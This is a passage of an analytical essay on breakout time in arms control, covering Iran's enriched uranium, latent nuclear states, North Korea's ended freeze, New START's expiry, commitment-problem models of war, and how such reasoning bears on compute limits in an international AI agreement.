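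Since then Iran has let inspectors into only one declared facility, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, though the concern is about other sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in March 2026 that a little over 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium was probably still in the Isfahan tunnels, with some more at Natanz. Two hundred kilograms would be enough for nearly five bombs. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before Israel attacked. In November it said it was "increasingly concerned" about that plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

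A hidden plant could be small. If Iran could recover the uranium it had enriched to 60 per cent, about 200 centrifuges of the type it was installing in 2025 could enrich one bomb's worth to weapons grade in a month. This estimate excludes setup time and any losses.

There is no public evidence that Iran has tried. Israel does not allege that Iran is enriching uranium, and Grossi said in October that nothing suggested Iran had attempted to repair or rebuild the damaged sites (*Asharq Al-Awsat*, November 2026). But outsiders now depend on satellite images and intelligence agencies, and the agencies' earlier assessments of Iran's intentions were largely assessments of Khamenei, who was killed in the opening strikes of the 2026 war.

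Diplomacy has not yet brought the inspectors back. In a June memorandum that followed an April ceasefire, Iran agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States agreed to waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Iran also repeated its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. The two governments had 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement, but the memorandum soon collapsed over control of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route for much of the Gulf's oil.

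In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Iran replied in mid-November that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. Gulf News reported in *Iran raises prospect of 90% uranium enrichment* that the deputy foreign minister suggested the inspectors' purpose might be to find out how well American bombs had worked. Iran's foreign minister has since said that its uranium will not leave the country and that the June memorandum is off the table. By 1 December mediators were still passing messages after months of deadlock, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

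### The dispute over the expiry dates

American supporters and opponents of the deal both accepted that the one-year breakout time would not last. Barack Obama told NPR in April 2015 that it might shrink almost to zero in years 13 to 15. He argued that the United States would by then know far more about the programme, and that a later president could still act. When Trump withdrew three years later, he called the expiry dates unacceptable. The restrictions behind the one-year figure were due to start expiring in January 2026, and the caps on the uranium stock and enrichment level would have ended in 2031.

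Defenders of the deal can point out that the limits worked for as long as both sides kept them. Iran's breakout time stayed at about a year, inspectors found no significant breach before the United States withdrew, and no centrifuge limit could have prevented that withdrawal, which began the deal's collapse. It is harder to credit the limits with preventing a bomb, because Iran did not build one before the deal or after its collapse either, though its breakout time was far shorter in both periods. The United States assesses that Iran's leaders gave up their weapons programme in 2003, so they might not have tried to build a bomb in 2017 whatever the limits were.

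Critics reply that a limit with an end date only postpones the problem, and that Iran kept what it needed to resume. This argument has some support, because Iran learned things after 2019 that inspectors cannot undo by sealing centrifuges in storage. State Department officials expected that returning to the deal's original limits would give a breakout time of less than a year, because Iran had gained experience with better centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service quotes Brewer's 2021 view that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines in a breakout.

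Iran gained most of that experience after the limits had begun to collapse, so it largely resulted from losing the deal. Iran would have gained some of it anyway under its plan to replace its IR-1s. The 2015 limits would provide less time now than they did then. The Arms Control Association, which thinks the original deal was effective, agrees that a new one must be different.

If everyone had kept the deal, it would now be in its eleventh year. Iran's breakout time would be starting to fall from a year, perhaps towards the four months that the Institute for Science and International Security estimated for the end of year 13. The cap on its uranium stock would still apply, and inspectors would still have access to Natanz. Instead, the IAEA cannot locate uranium that could be enough for several bombs, and what will happen to it is still unsettled after two wars.

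That comparison favours the deal for 2026, but it is much less helpful for the years after 2031. The cap on Iran's stock would have ended by then, and Iran could lawfully have built the commercial-scale enrichment industry the deal had ruled out. Supporters were relying on governments to negotiate a further agreement before that happened, or on Iran to want a bomb less. The United States left in the deal's third year, so nobody found out whether they were right.

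## What have states done when they could build or resume quickly?

Iran is one of about thirty countries that have built plants able to make the material for a bomb, and most of the others never made a bomb. Their history is the best available check on the view, held by sceptics of verified limits, that a party able to resume quickly will eventually do so, although the group is smaller and more mixed than it first looks.

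### How many stopped short

In the 1960s forecasters predicted that dozens of states would acquire nuclear weapons. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) examines why they were wrong. Levite reviewed documented cases of countries that had started towards a bomb and turned back, and suggested that many were hedging. He credited the small number of nuclear powers mostly to the United States, which he said had created a political climate that encouraged countries to stop. Such histories rely on documents that governments tend to keep secret, and Levite (2019) warned that the study of these reversals can contribute little without good primary data.

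Before *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015), estimates of how many countries could build a bomb ran from 34 to 69, because analysts had used stand-ins such as steel production or possession of a research reactor. One index gave Colombia and Peru its top score. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted only countries with a plant to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel (*reprocessing*), and they wanted at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons.

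Later counts differ slightly, with 32 latent states in Whitlark and Mehta (2019) and 33 in Fuhrmann's 2024 book. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, thirteen of the 33 only ever made gram quantities of fissile material in a laboratory, ten could make enough for at least one bomb but did not build one, and ten built weapons. So about three in ten latent states built weapons, but the share was half among those that could make enough material for a bomb.

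Fuhrmann and Tkach code 22 of their 31 countries as having built at least one plant partly for military use, and 21 as having built one in secret. So about a dozen countries took up enrichment or reprocessing partly for military use and ended up without a weapon. They are better evidence of restraint than a country like the Netherlands, which showed no serious interest in having a weapon. The figure of 21 is a minimum, because plants that remain hidden can't be counted.

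### What being close to a bomb is worth

A government has a reason to stay just short of a bomb if doing so makes other countries less likely to threaten or attack it. Fuhrmann and Tkach looked for this effect in records of military disputes from 1945 to 2000. For each pair of countries in each year, they estimated the chance that one would threaten or use force against the other. The chance was nearly 40 per cent lower if the potential target had an enrichment or reprocessing plant but no bomb. They called the result preliminary and did not claim that the plants caused the difference.

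In 2017, Mehta and Whitlark studied violent disputes using a different research design and found no such protection. They also found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions, and concluded that Iran's nuclear capability would probably do more harm than good to its economy and security. Iran's experience since then fits their forecast, though one country cannot settle a disagreement between two statistical studies.

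Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, argues that the effect of acquiring an enrichment or reprocessing plant depends on whether the country seems to be racing for a bomb. He compared pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010 in which one acquired such a plant with pairs in which neither did, using votes at the United Nations to measure how closely their foreign policies agreed. The rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more alike when the country with the new plant held back from a bomb, an effect that lasted at least six years, and 10 to 32 per cent less alike when it raced. Restrained countries also went through fewer international crises, while those that raced ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

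UN votes are a loose measure of how well two rivals get on. A bigger problem is that Fuhrmann had to decide which programmes counted as racing. A scholar can do this with archives and hindsight, but a government watching its neighbour's centrifuges has to guess. Much can depend on that guess, as in Israel's decision to attack Iran in 2025.

States have also used latency to bargain. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studied how South Korea, Japan and North Korea used their nuclear programmes to get concessions from Washington. South Korea, for example, tried to acquire a plutonium capability in the early 1970s to keep American troops from leaving. Volpe found that a country has most leverage around the point where it can make bomb material. Before that point, few believe its threat to build a bomb, and well beyond it, as with Iran, few believe its promise not to. A country that builds the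 bomb can no longer bargain with that promise, which is another reason to wait.

Mattiacci and Jones reported in 2016 that latent states were more likely to start a weapons programme and also more likely to abandon one. They argue that a country that keeps its civilian plants can restart easily, so it gives up less by stopping. If they are right, the ability to resume, which sceptics treat as the flaw in an agreement, may also make some governments willing to accept one.

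### Is latency harmless, then?

The record does not support so strong a conclusion. Only twenty countries could make enough material for a bomb, and ten of them built one. Even if those twenty were a random sample, that result would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent.

They are also far from random. Several of the countries that held back, such as Japan and West Germany, had an American promise of protection that they might have lost by building a bomb. Others had built their plants for reasons unrelated to weapons. Some countries still have such reasons to build. According to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026), some are considering their own enrichment plants because Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's capacity and they fear a cut in supply.

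Threatened penalties explain some of the remaining restraint. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but have discouraged other countries from starting one. This deterrence is hard to observe because the governments that fear sanctions never start a programme. Counting only the programmes that sanctions failed to stop therefore understates the effect of the threat, and attributing latent states' restraint to their own inclination overlooks it.

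Restraint also depends on what other countries do. Kaplow analysed weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the non-proliferation regime were more likely to pursue a bomb after several recent violations by others. A long period of compliance is therefore weaker evidence of future restraint than it seems, since the same countries might pursue a bomb if a few of their neighbours broke the rules.

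Some leaders do try to build a bomb quickly. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of Fuhrmann's book, describes how Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme immediately after invading Kuwait in August 1990. It was meant to produce one crude bomb by April 1991, using reactor fuel that IAEA inspectors were monitoring. American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait at the end of February, before the bomb was due. They were responding to the invasion, not the crash programme, so their acting in time was due more to luck than to an adequate safety margin.

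### Japan: tonnes of plutonium and no bomb

Japan has been separating plutonium from spent fuel since 1977. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France, which had reprocessed fuel for Japanese power companies. The roughly 8.6 tonnes kept in Japan would make more than 1,000 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. The plutonium comes from power reactors, so it is less convenient for weapons than plutonium made for that purpose, but a capable designer could use it.

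Fuhrmann cites a 1999 estimate by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that Japan could have a crude bomb within a year. Others have estimated two years, or less than six months. Inspectors regularly check Japan's plutonium, and no serious observer thinks Japan has a weapon.

Scholars disagree about whether Japan is hedging on purpose. Two former defence ministers have described the nuclear programme as a kind of deterrent. *Japan's nuclear latency* (Albessard, 2022) notes that former prime minister Shinzo Abe said the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for defence, and that people close to him wanted a hedging strategy. Hughes (2008) found that Japanese leaders had made sure the law would not seriously obstruct a bomb, but doubted they had put any hedging strategy into practice.

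Japan would lose a great deal by building a bomb. It relies on American protection, imports its uranium, and has agreements under which suppliers could demand their nuclear material and equipment back. Government studies around 1970 and in 1995 both concluded that a bomb would leave the country worse off. A rush to build one would also be hard to hide, because inspectors would notice missing plutonium while Japan still had months of work left.

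### North Korea: a freeze that ended in ten days

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon, containing an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for perhaps four to six bombs. Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States that October, North Korea froze the reactor, its reprocessing plant and the construction of two larger reactors. In return it was to get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and, eventually, two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. IAEA inspectors lived at the site and put seals and cameras on the equipment.

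The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, but the rods stayed in the country. North Korea did not have to ship them out until work on the promised reactors was well advanced, and that work fell years behind. Meanwhile North Korea pursued uranium enrichment in secret. American officials confronted it with the evidence in October 2002, and in November the United States and its partners suspended the oil deliveries.

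North Korea then moved quickly:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announced that it would end the freeze |
| 22 December | It began removing seals and disabling cameras |
| 27 December | It ordered the inspectors out |
| 31 December | The last inspectors left |
| 10 January 2003 | It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| February 2003 | It restarted the reactor |
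| End of June 2003 | By its own account, it finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods |

Inspectors detected North Korea's breakout on its first day, but that did not stop it. The country took about six months to go from breaking the first seal to reprocessing the last fuel rod. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council took no action. The United States was about to invade Iraq, and an attack on Yongbyon would have put Seoul at risk from North Korean artillery. The council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

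North Korea seems to have understood the value of showing others its nuclear capability. Fuhrmann describes a visit by American experts, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Their hosts handed Hecker a glass jar of plutonium metal and told the group that they had now seen North Korea's deterrent, although nobody had shown them a weapon.

The freeze still halted construction of the two larger reactors, which could have made far more plutonium each year than the small one. They decayed during the halt, and North Korea never finished them. But the freeze did not deal with the plutonium that already existed. If the rods had left the country in 1995, North Korea would have had to run its reactor for several years to replace them.

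### Warheads kept in storage

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each bomber as one. It did not limit warheads in storage, and both sides kept many. The American stockpile was about 3,700 warheads in 2023, roughly half of them in storage. American planners openly call the stored warheads a hedge, and many could go back onto existing missiles, which carry fewer warheads than they have room for.

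Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that both countries could roughly double their deployed arsenals in this way. Each of the 400 American land-based missiles carries one warhead, but about half could carry three. If the United States also refilled 50 empty silos, its land-based force could go from 400 warheads to 950. Its submarines could carry about 1,920, around twice their usual load.

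The speed of such a build-up depends on the weapon. Crews could load bombers within days or weeks. Submarines would take months, since they have to return to port in turn, and the land-based missiles would probably take more than a year. The warheads and missiles already exist, so nobody has to produce new bomb material.

Neither the United States nor Russia loaded its stored warheads in bulk while New START lasted. In September 2022, in the last full exchange of data, the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia 1,549. On-site inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The State Department later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

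The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he said he wanted a new treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister said the following week that Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as Washington did. Congress had already set aside 62 million dollars to reopen submarine missile tubes that the US Navy had closed to comply with the treaty, and had barred the Pentagon from spending the money before March 2026.

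Each side can still count the other's silos and submarines from space. Without inspections, it cannot reliably tell how many warheads each missile carries, so it might miss the early stages of a build-up.

### Why the cases came out differently

Technical readiness would have been a poor guide to which state broke out. North Korea was the one that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it still had to extract its plutonium from fuel rods. The United States and Russia already had finished warheads, and Japan had hundreds of times more separated plutonium at home than North Korea had in its rods.

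North Korea had the strongest motive to build a weapon. It had lost its Soviet protector, President Bush had named it in 2002 as part of an "axis of evil" along with Iraq, and it could see that the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. It also had less to lose than Japan from being caught, since it was already under American sanctions and had little trade. Discovery would have endangered Japan's alliance with the United States and its energy supply.

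Rivalry might have given the United States and Russia a motive to add warheads quickly, but they had little to gain from it. If either had added a thousand, the other would still have had submarines at sea able to destroy the first, and a reserve of its own warheads to load in response. Aschenbrenner makes roughly this point about the arms control of the 1980s. Being able to use a stored capability at once matters mainly because it gives others less time to react, and here reacting late would have done them little harm.

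No state in these cases had both a capability that was ready to use and a large reward for using it first. Stored warheads are the closest parallel to a stored AI model, because both are finished products, but an extra thousand warheads would not give the United States or Russia a lasting advantage. Sceptics expect a lead in AI to give its owner such an advantage. Whether American and Russian restraint is a guide to AI depends on whether the sceptics are right.

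## Why can a sincere promise fail to bind?

Sceptics who expect a lead in AI to last conclude that governments will abandon a limit even if they promised sincerely and would prefer to keep it. Political scientists developed this reasoning while trying to explain why two governments go to war when both would be better off at peace.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that expect to fight could avoid that destruction by agreeing on roughly the division that the war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. One explanation is that each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has a reason to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which a settlement exists that both sides prefer to war, but at least one would have a reason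 to break it later.

Inspections can help when the problem is secrecy. Benson and Wen (2012) compared a model in which states can arm in secret with one in which others can verify what they do, and found that inspections made peace and non-proliferation more likely in most circumstances. But a commitment problem can remain even with perfect inspection. Fearon assumes in these cases that each government knows the other's strength and motives, that the motives never change, and that both would like to avoid the costs of fighting. They still cannot trust each other, because one of them will have a reason to go back on its word.

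Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. A sheriff could hold them to an agreement to leave each other alone. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise that the other should believe. Repeated dealings often keep people honest because a cheat can expect to suffer for it next time, but that doesn't help the gunslingers, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

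The same difficulty arises when one state is growing stronger than another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for it, which a simplified example can illustrate. Two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of it, leaving the winner 80. The rising state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 70 per cent chance once its new weapons are ready.

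| | Rising state gets | Declining state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War today, on average | 32 | 48 |
| An even split that lasts | 50 | 50 |
| Peace after the new weapons are ready | At least 56 | At most 44 |

Both states prefer the even split to a war today. But once the rising state has its weapons, it could expect 56 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 50. The declining state can foresee this. It expects 44 if it waits and 48 if it attacks now, so it attacks, and both end up with less than the even split would have given them.

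If the new weapons raised the rising state's chance of winning only to 60 per cent, it could expect 48 from a war and would have no reason to abandon the even split. Under Powell's condition, if both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when the change in the odds, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, is larger than the share that the war destroys. The original example meets this condition, because 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24 and the war destroys 0.2. Small or slow changes in power do not meet it, but a new weapon that arrives quickly might.

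Fearon points out that the declining state in this situation fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power partly because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's ally Austria. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a war, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

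Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know it would be worthless once the balance had shifted. Fearon suggests that the rising state could solve this by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. An arms agreement does this when it removes equipment. An agreement that leaves the equipment in place and relies on a promise not to use it does much less, because the state can still bring about the shift in power whenever it chooses. A short breakout time makes that shift faster, and so makes Powell's condition easier to meet.

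### When complying pays

Whether a state keeps a limit depends partly on what it expects to get by breaking it. Suppose complying is worth C to the state, a breakout that nobody answers in time is worth T, and the contested race that follows a timely answer is worth R. T is larger than C, and C is larger than R. If p is the chance of a timely answer, a breakout is worth pR + (1 − p)T on average. The state complies if C is at least that much, which means that:

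p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The numerator is what the state gains if it gets away with a breakout. The denominator is how much better off the state is if it gets away with the breakout than if it provokes a race.

With C = 10, T = 16 and R = 4, the state complies if the chance of a timely answer is at least 6/12, or one half. If the chance is 40 per cent, a breakout is worth 11.2 on average, more than the 10 from complying, so the state breaks out. At 60 per cent a breakout is worth only 8.8, so the state complies. The numbers are made up, but changing them one at a time shows how much the result depends on the stakes.

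| Case | C | T | R | Chance of a timely answer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 16 | 4 | 50% |
| A much larger prize for breaking out | 10 | 40 | 4 | 83% |
| A smaller prize for breaking out | 10 | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| A more valuable agreement | 13 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| A harsher answer | 10 | 16 | −8 | 25% |
| An answer that only restores the old position | 10 | 16 | 10 | 100% |

The chance of a timely response is the chance that breakout time exceeds response time. An agreement with a long breakout time can therefore still fail if the gain from breaking out is large enough, and one with a short breakout time can hold if the gain is small. If T is no larger than C, the state complies even when it is certain that nobody would respond.

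The calculation assumes that the other parties are complying. Complying is worth less to a state that suspects a rival will break out first. If the state puts the chance of this at one in five, and being left behind is worth nothing, complying is worth 8 instead of 10. With the other values unchanged, the state will then comply only if the chance of a timely answer to its own breakout is at least two-thirds. If the true chance is 60 per cent, two governments with this much suspicion of each other would both break an agreement that they would have kept if they trusted each other. Inspections can reduce the suspicion by showing that the rival has not started to break out.

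The calculation also treats the chance of a timely answer as fixed, although the time available to respond may shrink during a long pause.

### After detection

A timely answer requires inspectors to notice the violation early enough and governments to act on it. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of noticing in time, and governments then have a 50 per cent chance of acting effectively, the chance of a timely answer is 47.5 per cent, which is too low to make compliance worthwhile in the starting case above. Perfect inspection would raise it to exactly 50 per cent. If governments had only a 40 per cent chance of acting effectively, no inspection system could make compliance worthwhile.

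Iklé made this point without the algebra in his 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". His doubts about responses that merely restore the old military balance correspond to the last row of the table. A violator that loses nothing by being caught will comply only if it is certain of being caught and answered. Iklé described such a violator's view of the odds as "heads you lose, tails we're even", a phrase Roberts quotes.

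Iklé wanted the injured countries to go further. He thought they should conclude from a violation that the violator was hostile, give up negotiated restraint and spend more on their own forces until the violator was worse off than if it had complied. In the calculation, this lowers R. But he recognised that the countries carrying out the punishment would have to pay for more weapons and accept a more dangerous arms race. That can make them less likely to act. Cutting R from 4 to −8 lowers the chance of a timely answer that the agreement needs from 50 to 25 per cent, but this doesn't help if the expense and danger make governments only 20 per cent likely to respond so harshly.

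Iklé was pessimistic about the political response too. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. The injured country might also put its long-term policies ahead of reversing a violation that had already succeeded. He had little faith in world opinion, partly because people forget quickly.

Forty years later, Roberts found that the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many of which had their own bodies for handling disputes, and that the Security Council had taken on a formal role in several. Sanctions sometimes seemed to work. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 agreement with North Korea, credited sanctions with helping to persuade its leaders to accept it. The agreement collapsed the year after Roberts published his article.

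Treaties with many members also had a weakness that Iklé had less reason to consider, since he was mostly thinking about Washington and Moscow. A violation may threaten only a few members, leaving the rest little reason to help respond. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq. He added that some governments probably found it more convenient to dispute the United States' evidence than to join in punishing anyone. A frontier AI model in the wrong hands might worry more countries than a North Korean bomb does, but they would still have to agree on who should bear the burden of stopping it.

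### Rearming in a disarmed world

If the nuclear powers abolished their weapons, they would still know how to make them. Writers have argued since the Cold War about whether a world of disarmed states that could all rearm would be safer than the present one. Their dispute is useful for judging how dangerous the ability to rearm is when no state has an arsenal.

Jonathan Schell, a *New Yorker* writer, took the optimistic side in *The Abolition*, which The New Republic dates to 1983. He had rejected deterrence through the threat of mutual destruction, but he thought the shared ability to rebuild would deter countries from cheating. If one country secretly rebuilt its weapons or attacked another, its victims would rebuild theirs, and the first country would gain nothing. A hostile review in The New York Review of Books objected that this left the world living under nuclear deterrence, which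 Schell's earlier writing had seemed to condemn. That description is fair, but a country that needs weeks or months to make a bomb cannot destroy a city within the hour because of a false alarm, and the delay gives governments time to find out what is happening.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of deterrence, expected the delay before countries could rearm to make everyone more nervous. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, predicted that after abolition the United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps a dozen other countries would keep plans to rebuild at a moment's notice and lists of each other's nuclear plants to bomb first. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) reprints. Whoever made the first few weapons could use them to coerce the others,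 so each country would want to strike before that happened. Because no treaty could remove the ability to rearm, Schelling thought the practical question was what would make rearming not worthwhile.

The political scientist Charles Glaser, in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998), also disagreed with the optimists, arguing that a disarmed world could be less stable than one in which countries keep secure arsenals, because a rival's first few warheads could be the only ones in existence. His objection is strongest between rivals, which matter most here since friendly countries would be unlikely to race to rearm. Schell recognised this difficulty in *The Power of Abolition*, asking whether abolition could be "robust enough to include rivals, even enemies".

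Suppose two disarmed countries each need six months to build ten warheads. One starts, and the other notices after a month and starts too. The first country will have warheads a month before the second does. If it could use that month to destroy the second country's factories, the second would never finish. Both would know this beforehand, so each would be afraid of starting late. But if the second country had spread its factories and bomb material over enough sites, some would survive, and the first country would have to expect nuclear retaliation soon after attacking. Schell's deterrent works only in the second situation, even though the breakout time is six months in both.

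In *Arms and Influence*, part of which Isegoria reprints, Schelling had described a similar choice for ordinary nuclear forces. A country can protect its ability to retaliate by launching its missiles quickly on warning or by building missiles that can survive an attack, such as those on submarines. Money spent on one is unavailable for the other. Launching quickly may deter, but it creates a terrible choice when the warning is ambiguous. A disarmed country that relied on starting its factories faster than its neighbours could start theirs would face the same problem, because it would have to act on every rumour.

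Brookings' *A Skeptic's Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (2016) takes a position between the two camps, arguing that an abolition treaty might contribute to stability if governments designed it well but could be hazardous if they did not. The example of the two countries suggests that a good design would have to give each country a way to rebuild that its rivals could not destroy during a short head start.

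### When being first matters

Fearon formalizes this for ordinary war. A peaceful settlement can hold without outside enforcement only if the advantage of attacking first is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. He measures that advantage as the difference between a country's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if it is attacked first.

Suppose a war would cause each of two equal countries losses worth 15 per cent of what they are fighting over, for a total of 30 per cent. If the attacker wins 60 per cent of the time, attacking first raises a country's chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent. That gain of 20 points is smaller than the combined losses, so some divisions are still safe from attack by either side. If the attacker wins 80 per cent of the time, the gain is 60 points, and no division is safe. Both countries would still prefer an even split to war,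 but each would do better by attacking first than by keeping to it.

Powell adds that a country that decides not to strike first gives its rival the chance to do so, and in that sense makes its rival stronger. Similarly, when both sides of an arms limit can resume quickly, each month that one government leaves its equipment idle gives the other a chance to start first.

Breakout time does not appear in Fearon's condition. A short breakout time is dangerous if the first country to move gains an advantage it can use before the others catch up. It is much less dangerous if the others can match the new capability before it matters, as the United States and Russia could with their stored warheads. A short breakout time can also help the country that moves second, because that country can build quickly too. An agreement that leaves both sides with a lot of idle capacity may therefore be easier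 to break but give them less reason to break it.

It also matters whether the advantage grows gradually or suddenly. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which one country repeatedly demands territory from another, and each gain makes it slightly stronger for the next demand. The weaker country never fights, as long as small concessions cause only small changes in the odds of winning a war. The result changes if there is a threshold, such as a mountain pass that gives its owner a sudden military advantage. If both countries care enough about the future, the one holding the pass may fight rather than hand it over.

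A state's first nuclear weapon is plausibly a threshold of this kind, while its hundredth is not. For AI, the sceptics' case is much stronger if some level of capability works like the mountain pass than if each extra month of lead adds a little more advantage. *Situational Awareness*, where Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of months could be decisive, assumes something close to a threshold. So does *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state develops it. If the advantage grows gradually, governments would have repeated opportunities to adjust the agreement as the balance changed.

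Even a large advantage in moving first does not guarantee a breakdown. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, yet Fearon notes that they had lived in peace with the same military technology until then. They began to worry about mobilising second only late in the crisis, and to the end they weighed that worry against the political disadvantages of striking first. He concludes that first-strike advantages are more likely to make other disputes harder to settle than to cause a war on their own. The advantage of breakout might similarly leave an AI agreement intact for years, then make it collapse during a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

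### Which deals can states make?

The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe have studied how these incentives affect nuclear agreements. Their *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that is working on a bomb and a rival that can see its progress only imperfectly. Without a deal, the rival watches until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Chance plays a large part, because the rival does not know when the programme will advance or when it will find out. It may learn of the bomb too late, or attack a programme that was further from success than it believed.

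Two years later, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe asked when the two states could agree to stop the programme. In their theory, a deal is possible only if the alternative is a damaging conflict, because otherwise the rival has no reason to make concessions. States are most likely to reach a deal either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the rival thinks the bomb is close. The threat of sanctions is enough to enforce an early deal, but a late one needs the threat of immediate conflict and must also give more to the state with the programme. A state that expects a generous late deal will therefore refuse an early one and keep working, so a rival's willingness to negotiate at the last moment can encourage states to bring their programmes to that point.

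The 2015 agreement with Iran looks like a late deal. Iran was already close to a bomb's worth of uranium, and it kept far more centrifuges than the United States had first proposed. Enforcement fits that pattern less well. After Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, apparent sabotage damaged the Natanz plant in 2020 and 2021, but no state openly bombed Iran's enrichment plants until 2025. The United States had left the agreement by 2019, though, so Iran's case is weak evidence about whether a threat of force would have kept Iran in compliance if the United States had stayed in the deal.

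How long a deal lasts depends partly on whether its enforcement stays credible, and staying ready to attack costs money every year. Powell describes a separate route to war, without any shift in power, in which a country may decide that deterring a threat indefinitely will cost more than trying to eliminate it once. A late deal enforced by the threat of immediate conflict is exposed to this risk, since the enforcing side has to keep its forces and intelligence ready for as long as the deal runs.

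Spaniel (2019) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about deals in which one state makes concessions to another in return for it not building a bomb. In his model, a state does not build if it believes its rival would attack to stop it, or if building costs too much. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions worth as much as the weapons programme would be, and the state accepts. The rival keeps its promise because it knows that the state would start building if the concessions stopped.

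That threat was not enough to keep the United States in the agreement with Iran. After the United States withdrew, Iran resumed much of what it had given up, roughly as Spaniel's argument would predict. An agreement that removed Iran's ability to enrich uranium might have prevented that expansion, but it would also have left Iran less to bargain with once the sanctions returned, and so less reason to sign.

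## How long would it take to break out of a limit on AI?

Analysts could estimate Iran's breakout time because they knew the target, about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent target for AI. Depending on which capability they forbid, a developer with the same chips could be hours or more than a year away from reaching it.

### What would the agreement forbid?

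The easiest thing to define is a training run above a certain size, measured in arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Inspectors could estimate the operations from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The drafters set the limit low because, they admit, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released by 2025, took roughly four and five times as many operations as the ban would allow.

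Crossing such a low limit would be more like Iran enriching uranium past 3.67 per cent than like Iran having a bomb. It would be a violation and a warning, but the dangerous capability would still be some distance away. Nobody can calculate that distance for AI as physicists could for uranium, and it shrinks as algorithms improve, because a training run of the same size then produces a better model.

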